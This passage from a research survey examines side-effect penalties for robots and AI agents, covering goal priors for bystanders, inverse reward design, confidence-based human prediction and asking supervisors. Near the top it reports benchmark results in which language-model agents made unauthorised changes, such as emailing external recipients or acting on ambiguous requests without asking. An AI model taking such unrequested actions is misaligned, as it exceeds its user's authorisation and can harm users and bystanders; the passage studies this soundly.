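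For every task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised. A program compared this list with the changes the agent made, so no person or language model had to judge each run. Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. Half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected something outside the workspace, such as an email to an external recipient. The share of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

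The 12.8% includes runs on 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. For example, a user might ask for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. Agents made changes without asking in 38.8% of the runs on these tasks. The benchmark sets no goal for ambiguous tasks, so every run on them counts as successful, and those where the agent didn't ask make up about three quarters of the successful runs with unauthorised changes. In the tasks with a clear request, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is the better estimate of how often agents do what they were asked and something more.

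The results show that completing a task is poor evidence that an agent has left everything else alone. They provide much less evidence about goal priors, because no agent had to estimate what colleagues or customers wanted. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the agents didn't know what these people wanted or failed to use what they knew. The most common failure involved uncertainty about the user's wishes, which better knowledge of bystanders wouldn't resolve.

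The benchmark also measures authorisation, which can differ from harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting that includes external partners, and sending them new invitations counts as a violation. The partners are bystanders who would probably want to know that the meeting has moved, so an agent with a good goal prior might score worse on this task. Moving the meeting counts as compliant because the user requested it, even if it harms a partner who can't attend at the new time.

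Telling agents to confirm changes before making them reduced three models' violations by 52% to 71%, but the models also achieved the user's goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often. A goal prior might make this drop smaller, because the agent could ask only when somebody was likely to object.

### Language models and side-effect penalties

No paper on arXiv appears to put goals proposed by a language model directly into a side-effect penalty. In the nearest work, a language model scores events. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate descriptions such as "breaking a vase" from −10 to 10 and included the ratings in the agent's reward. In a gridworld with a vase on the shortest path, an ordinary agent hit the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes, and the agent with the ratings never did. This followed work from 2023 in which Kwon and colleagues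 had a language model mark an agent's behaviour as good or bad and used the marks as the agent's reward.

The ratings caused trouble when Wang added them up. GPT-3.5 gave −3 to a broken vase and −10 to killing a person, so an agent forced to choose would kill one person to avoid breaking ten vases. Wang solved this by also having GPT-3.5 compare the two outcomes as a whole. It ranked the broken vases as the better outcome, and the agent eventually learned to spare the person. A penalty built from value functions could have the same problem if a designer gave every goal a value of 1, since ten minor inconveniences would then outweigh one disaster.

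Wang's method rates an event without accounting for who it affects or what they want. A broken vase gets −3 whether its owner treasures it or was about to throw it away. Likewise, "leaving a pallet in front of a workbench" would get the same rating whether the carpenter needs the bench that day or the workshop is closed. Wang suggests giving the model more context, such as that the vase is expensive and belongs to someone else.

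*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) comes closer to the form of a future-task penalty. Its agent estimates the values of states in imagined situations and compares each action's effect with that of doing nothing. A designer could replace the imagined situations with goals from a language model and apply the future-task formula, estimating P(g) by repeated sampling and V_g(s) from the bystander's own abilities. LIRAS already converts descriptions into goals that a planning program can use, at least in gridworlds. Speed would be a problem in a real room, since BALI needed 12 to 14 seconds per step in its kitchen trials, with one person present and a search only two steps deep. A robot could save time by preparing the list of goals and their starting weights before anyone arrives, but it would still have to update them while people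 moved around it.

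## Goals the learned prior does not expect

A learned goal prior gives more protection to common goals and therefore less to rare ones. Suppose painters have used the workshop for years, so the robot has learned P(bench) = 0.01, and then a carpenter who needs the bench comes in. The penalty weight is still 10, and the detour still loses the robot 2 points. The penalty for blocking the bench is only 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1 points, so the robot blocks it. Equal weights on twenty goals would give a penalty of 0.5 points, which is five times as large but still too small to make the robot take the detour.

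If one visitor in a hundred wants the bench, the robot has made the right decision by the designer's standard, because over 100 deliveries it saves 200 points and causes one loss that the designer values at 10. But the whole loss falls on one person, and the same people may bear such losses in many places. This is especially likely for people with little influence over how a room looks and for groups whose variety language models understate.

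The result also depends on the convention that every goal is worth 1. If the bench had the only socket where a visitor could charge a wheelchair, and the designer counted its loss as 30, the penalty would be 3 points even at a probability of 0.01, and the robot would take the detour. A low probability does less harm when the penalty also accounts for how much people would lose.

### Small probabilities and zero

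Evidence can raise a small prior probability to the robot's threshold. A P(bench) of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and the threshold of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. To reach it, the robot needs evidence that is about 25 times (99/4) as probable if the visitor wants the bench than if the visitor doesn't. Tools on the bench, which were ten times as probable in the earlier example if the visitor wanted it, raise 0.01 only to 0.09. If the visitor also turns left, which favoured the bench by a factor of 2.7, the combined factor is 27 and P(bench) just passes 0.2.

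The robot needs this evidence before it puts the pallet down. It can correct a wrong prior over several mornings if the person visits regularly, but someone who comes only once may find the bench already blocked.

If P(bench) is exactly 0, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability by the strength of the evidence. Raising the penalty weight doesn't help either, since any weight times 0 is 0. Even the worst-case objective of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leaves the bench unprotected, because it includes only value functions with a probability above zero. If P(bench) were 0.01, or even 0.0001, that objective would protect the bench as fully as it protects the most likely goal. A designer who uses a worst-case rule should therefore worry more about which goals have a nonzero probability than about their exact probabilities.

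### Mixing in a broad prior

The usual remedy is to mix the learned prior with one that covers more goals:

P_mix(g) = (1 − ε) · P_learned(g) + ε/n

Here n is the number of goals on a broad list, and ε is the share of the probability that the designer spreads equally over them. With a share of 20% and twenty goals, a bench with a learned probability of 0 gets 0.2/20 = 0.01. Evidence can now raise this probability, but before it does, the penalty for blocking the bench rises by only 0.1 points at a penalty weight of 10. The designer would need to raise the weight to 200 to make the robot take the detour at once.

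A weight of 200 makes the robot extremely cautious about everything else. Suppose the learned prior gives the sink a probability of 0.6, which becomes 0.49 after mixing. The penalty for blocking the sink would then be 98 points. If any delivery disturbs people at the sink enough to lower the value of that goal by 0.1, the penalty is 9.8 points, and a robot that earns 8 points for the delivery leaves the pallet outside. A larger share doesn't solve the problem at a weight of 10, because even a share of 100% gives the bench a probability of only 0.05.

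Much of this excess caution is avoidable. A 20% share at a weight of 200 is equivalent to two separate penalties, one using the learned prior at a weight of 160 and one using equal probabilities at a weight of 40. Only the second protects the bench. If the designer keeps the second weight at 40 and returns the first to 10, the penalty for blocking the sink falls from 98 points to 8, and the penalty for the unavoidable disturbance falls from 9.8 to 0.8. The robot would still give up 2 points to protect any of the twenty goals, including those that nobody has.

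The broad prior also has to include the missing goal. Krakovna and colleagues used every possible state of the environment as a goal, so they did not need to draw up a list. They also argued that simple goal states cover many complicated ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking each of two vases can later do a task that needs both. A prior over simple states may therefore protect plans that nobody thought of, as long as the state description includes what those plans depend on.

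Adding even a very small share of a broad prior can help the robot to infer goals that the learned prior leaves out. Suppose the learned prior contains only the sink and the timber rack, both to the right of the door. The designer spreads a 1% share evenly over twenty places, so P(bench) starts at 0.0005. Four of the places, including the bench, are to the left. People step towards their goal 90% of the time, and a visitor comes in and walks left. P(bench) is 0.15 after three steps and 0.23 after four, which is enough for the detour. Without the 1% share, P(bench) would stay at 0 however far left the visitor walked.

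### Noticing that no listed goal fits

A robot can also look for signs that its list is incomplete. In the noisily rational model, α measures how reliably someone chooses good actions. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot infer α as it watched someone. They interpreted a low value as a sign that the robot's model fit badly rather than that the person was careless.

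The robot is a small drone that crosses a room where a bystander is walking. If the person walks straight towards a listed destination, the estimate of α rises and the drone predicts a narrow path. If the person goes somewhere else, the estimate falls, the drone's predictions spread over more of the room, and it keeps clear of a larger area. The drone also gradually gives less weight to older observations, because a model that fits someone now may not fit them a minute later.

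Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone's flight around them, so the people could not react to the drone. In one set of walks, people went to two listed destinations and then to an unlisted one. Drones with a high fixed α, a low fixed α and an inferred α all kept about the same minimum distance from the person, but the one that inferred α arrived several seconds sooner. In another set, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, and inferring α made the flights safer and faster.

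Avoiding a collision is easier than protecting a goal. The drone only has to predict where the person might be over the next few seconds, and it can spread its predictions over a known floor. A side-effect penalty requires predicting what the person will want to do there, perhaps hours later, without a complete list of possible goals to spread the predictions over.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to users who teach a robot arm. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the user's reward function and α. If the most probable α is low under every reward function the robot considers, it concludes that none of them explains what the user is doing.

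Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the correct reward function got a high α in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the list, the robot correctly found that no reward function based on its list fitted the demonstrations.

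The method sometimes inferred the wrong goal with confidence and sometimes treated a demonstration of a goal it could represent as noisy. In demonstrations from a different starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup near the table, most lowered it gradually. The ideal path under the robot's definition drops to the table immediately, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot's list of features included the right one. Combining all twelve demonstrations reduced both problems.

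The first mistake would be common with bystanders. Suppose the robot's list of goals omits an eyewash station next to the workshop sink. A visitor walking to the eyewash seems to be heading for the sink, so the robot has no reason to suspect that a goal is missing. It keeps the sink clear but may leave its pallet in front of the eyewash.

In a second study, 12 other people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. When they corrected a feature that wasn't on its list, the arm ended up closer to the intended behaviour if it estimated α than if it assumed a fixed value. When the feature was on the list, the two methods did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the arm estimated α, but they didn't rate it significantly better at understanding what they wanted.

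At α = 0, every action is equally probable under every reward function, so the robot learns nothing from the person and keeps its prior. This is reasonable when the robot would otherwise misinterpret a user's correction. With a side-effect penalty, however, the robot falls back on the prior that left out the bystander's goal. It would be better to increase ε, the share of the broad prior, as α falls, so that the robot protects more places when it understands less.

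Later systems use similar methods but still depend on a list. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) predicts how human-driven cars will move and widens the range of possible actions when confidence is low. It also warns that planning for everything a driver could physically do can be too conservative.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) met this problem with a wheeled robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres (*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*). Their program infers α and the goal for each person. With a list of 21 goals and five people in the room, it updated its predictions 11 times a second. At first the predictions filled most of the free space, which made the robot too cautious. The researchers fixed this by giving almost no probability to fast movement by anyone standing still.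 The robot then moved well enough but had some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour.

Research on goal recognition has the same limitation. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) infer where pedestrians, vehicles and simulated robots are going. Their program simulates a separate path to each candidate destination, so it can keep considering several destinations while the observed movement fits them all. A designer can add a destination without retraining the program, but somebody still has to think of it. Gusmão and colleagues also defined their task so that the true goal is always on the list of candidates. According to *GRAIL* (2026), a closed list is still the standard assumption, and handling goals outside it requires additional tools to detect or discover them.

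### Caution in unfamiliar situations

A robot could also treat gaps in its instructions as a reason for caution. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observed that designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind, so a reward function that works in those situations may not be a useful guide in a new one. The robot should therefore treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and trust it only in situations like those the designer considered.

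Let θ̃ be the weights that the designer wrote down, and θ the weights that express what the designer really wants. The robot first works out how it would behave under θ̃ in the training environment, and adds up the features it would encounter there, F̃. The posterior is then

P(θ | θ̃) ∝ exp( α · θ · F̃ ) · P(θ) / Z(θ)

Here α represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and Z(θ) corrects for how well the designer's other possible reward functions would have done. A candidate for the true reward function is probable if the designer's version leads to behavior in training that scores well under that candidate. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot runs ordinary IRL as if it had observed α demonstrations with the features F̃.

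In the paper's main example, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Since the training maps had no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, and it still represents uncertainty about whether lava is good or bad.

Knowing this doesn't change the robot's behaviour if it plans for the average reward function. If the possible weights on lava range from −1 to 1, the average is 0 and the robot drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw samples of θ from the posterior and choose the path that maximises

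Σₜ min θ · f(sₜ)

The minimum runs over the sampled weights, separately at each step. Two squares of lava now count as −2, so the robot takes any detour that lowers its reward by less than 2.

In tests on maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took its reward function literally. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the designer fitted the reward function directly to those numbers. It had much more difficulty when the designer first trained a classifier to sort the squares into dirt, grass and targets, then based the reward function on the classifier's output. The robot then had to approximate that reward function with a weighted sum of the 50 numbers and also work out how uncertain the weights were.

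The worst case depends on what the robot compares it with. If the starting state has a value of 0 under every sampled reward function, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The researchers got better results by comparing each path with the average features from training. This worked because the lava maps were similar enough to the training maps. The researchers expected the best comparison to vary between situations.

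These results show how to protect the designer's interests. The same rule would also protect a bystander's bench if blocking a bench never came up in training and some of the sampled reward functions penalised it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't expect the method to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reward function close to the true one, so a goal to which the prior gives zero probability remains a problem.

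The main objection is that the robot also avoids good things it hasn't seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about beneficial new states. If somebody built a ramp to make deliveries easier, a robot that had never been tested with ramps would avoid it.

The amount of caution can also depend arbitrarily on the number of samples. For the far-away vase, about which the robot had no evidence, the average loss over a bell-shaped prior was 0.40, or a penalty of 4 points. The worst of 100 samples from the same prior would typically be a loss of about 2.5, or 25 points. The penalty would keep growing with more samples, even though the robot had learned nothing new about the vase.

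### Asking people

An agent that doesn't know whether a side effect matters can ask its supervisor. Krakovna and colleagues describe one way to do this, minimax-regret querying, a 2018 method by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh. The agent starts with a list of features it may change and asks whether it may change others.

Regret is the difference between what an agent achieves and the most it could have achieved with full information. A minimax-regret rule keeps the largest possible regret as small as it can. Suppose a robot may ask one question before a delivery. It loses 2 points by going around a bench and 5 by going around a wet floor, and it must go around both unless it has permission not to. If it asks about the bench, it might still lose 5 points needlessly by avoiding the floor. Asking about the floor limits the needless loss to at most 2 points, so the robot should ask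 about the floor. This rule doesn't use a goal prior, so an unusual goal gets the same protection as a common one until the supervisor gives permission.

A robot that uses its goal prior to decide when to ask will rarely ask about unusual goals. If P(bench) is 0.2, blocking the bench and taking the detour each have an expected loss of 2 points. If the robot asks first, it takes the detour only when somebody wants the bench, which lowers the expected loss to 0.4, so asking is worth 1.6 points. If P(bench) is 0.01, blocking the bench has an expected loss of 0.1 and asking lowers it to 0.02, so asking is worth only 0.08, and at 0 it is worth nothing. An open question, such as whether anyone needs anything in the area the robot is about to block, would be more useful because it also covers goals that aren't on the list.

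*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that compares several demonstrations of the same task to decide what to ask the user. Someone who always keeps a cup upright probably cares about its orientation. If the distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it or may not have paid attention to it. The model therefore gives each feature its own α. When α is 0 for a feature, the demonstrations fit any weight on it equally well. The robot names the uncertain feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

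In a simulation and a study with a physical robot arm, these questions led to better estimates of the reward function than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which preferences to ask about. Both methods assume a list of candidate features, so a robot using either one cannot ask about anything missing from the list.

Bystanders are much harder to ask than users. The carpenter may arrive an hour after the robot has left, or may not know that the robot exists. The robot can ask its user on the carpenter's behalf, but the user may not know what the carpenter needs and may prefer the quicker delivery. If there is nobody suitable to ask, the robot can reduce the possible loss, for example by leaving the pallet on wheels. This helps any visitor who can push it, including one whose goal has a probability of 0 under the learned prior.

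The designer could also learn the penalty from feedback after the robot has acted, but feedback about rare goals comes slowly, and only after somebody has suffered the side effect. If one visitor in a hundred needs the bench and half of those who find it blocked complain, the first complaint will take 200 visits on average. In the record, visitors who needed the bench but left without complaining will look the same as those who didn't need it.

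### Learned and preference-blind penalties

Partly because of these difficulties, Krakovna and colleagues expected an automatic penalty to be more robust than one learned from human oversight. A penalty with equal weights doesn't depend on who used the workshop or whether anyone complained. Shah and colleagues objected that such penalties also discourage irreversible effects that people want. They argued that a robot can tell these effects apart from harmful ones by inferring people's preferences.

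Both sides can cite results from the 2019 gridworlds. The two preference-blind penalties discouraged the robot from delivering the battery that Alice's train needed, but they also kept it from breaking the far-away vase. The RLSP robot delivered the battery but broke the vase when given Alice's starting position.

The two errors tend to affect different people. If a preference-blind penalty stops the robot from doing something its user wants, the user will notice and can change the settings. But a bystander may have no way to correct a learned penalty that lets the robot damage something they need. This is a good reason to keep some preference-blind protection for bystanders, even if a designer would drop it for users.

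But preference-blind protection has its own bias towards users. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest penalty weight that still let the agent finish its task, so bystanders get only as much protection as the user's task allows. A preference-blind penalty can also work against bystanders directly, for example by discouraging the robot from removing a heavy crate that has trapped somebody's bicycle.

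Learning what people want doesn't remove the need for every preference-blind part of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues analysed a small example in which the environment changes permanently by default unless the agent prevents it. In the workshop, the change could be the carpenter gluing a chair. Without a baseline for comparison, the agent gains by interfering whenever

P(unglued) > (1 − γ) · P(glued)

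At γ = 0.99, the agent leaves the carpenter alone only if the glued chair is at least 100 times as likely a goal as the unglued one. The agent would stop the carpenter even if the learned prior gave the glued chair 0.98 and the unglued one 0.02, because an unglued chair keeps both goals possible. The inaction baseline solves this problem under any prior.

Krakovna and colleagues also suggested using the automatic penalty as a prior for a learned one, so people would have to teach the agent less. Suppose a designer starts with equal weights on twenty goals and counts each weight as one observed visit. If each complaint about the bench counts as one more visit to it, four complaints raise P(bench) from 0.05 to 5/24, or about 0.21, and the robot starts taking the detour.

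A prior based on a long record is much harder to change. If 5 of the last 500 visitors wanted the bench and a furniture-making class then starts using the workshop, the designer needs 119 complaints to raise P(bench) above 0.2. Giving less weight to old observations, as Fisac and colleagues' drone does, would let the robot adapt sooner, but it would gradually erase the evidence that someone needs the bench once a year.
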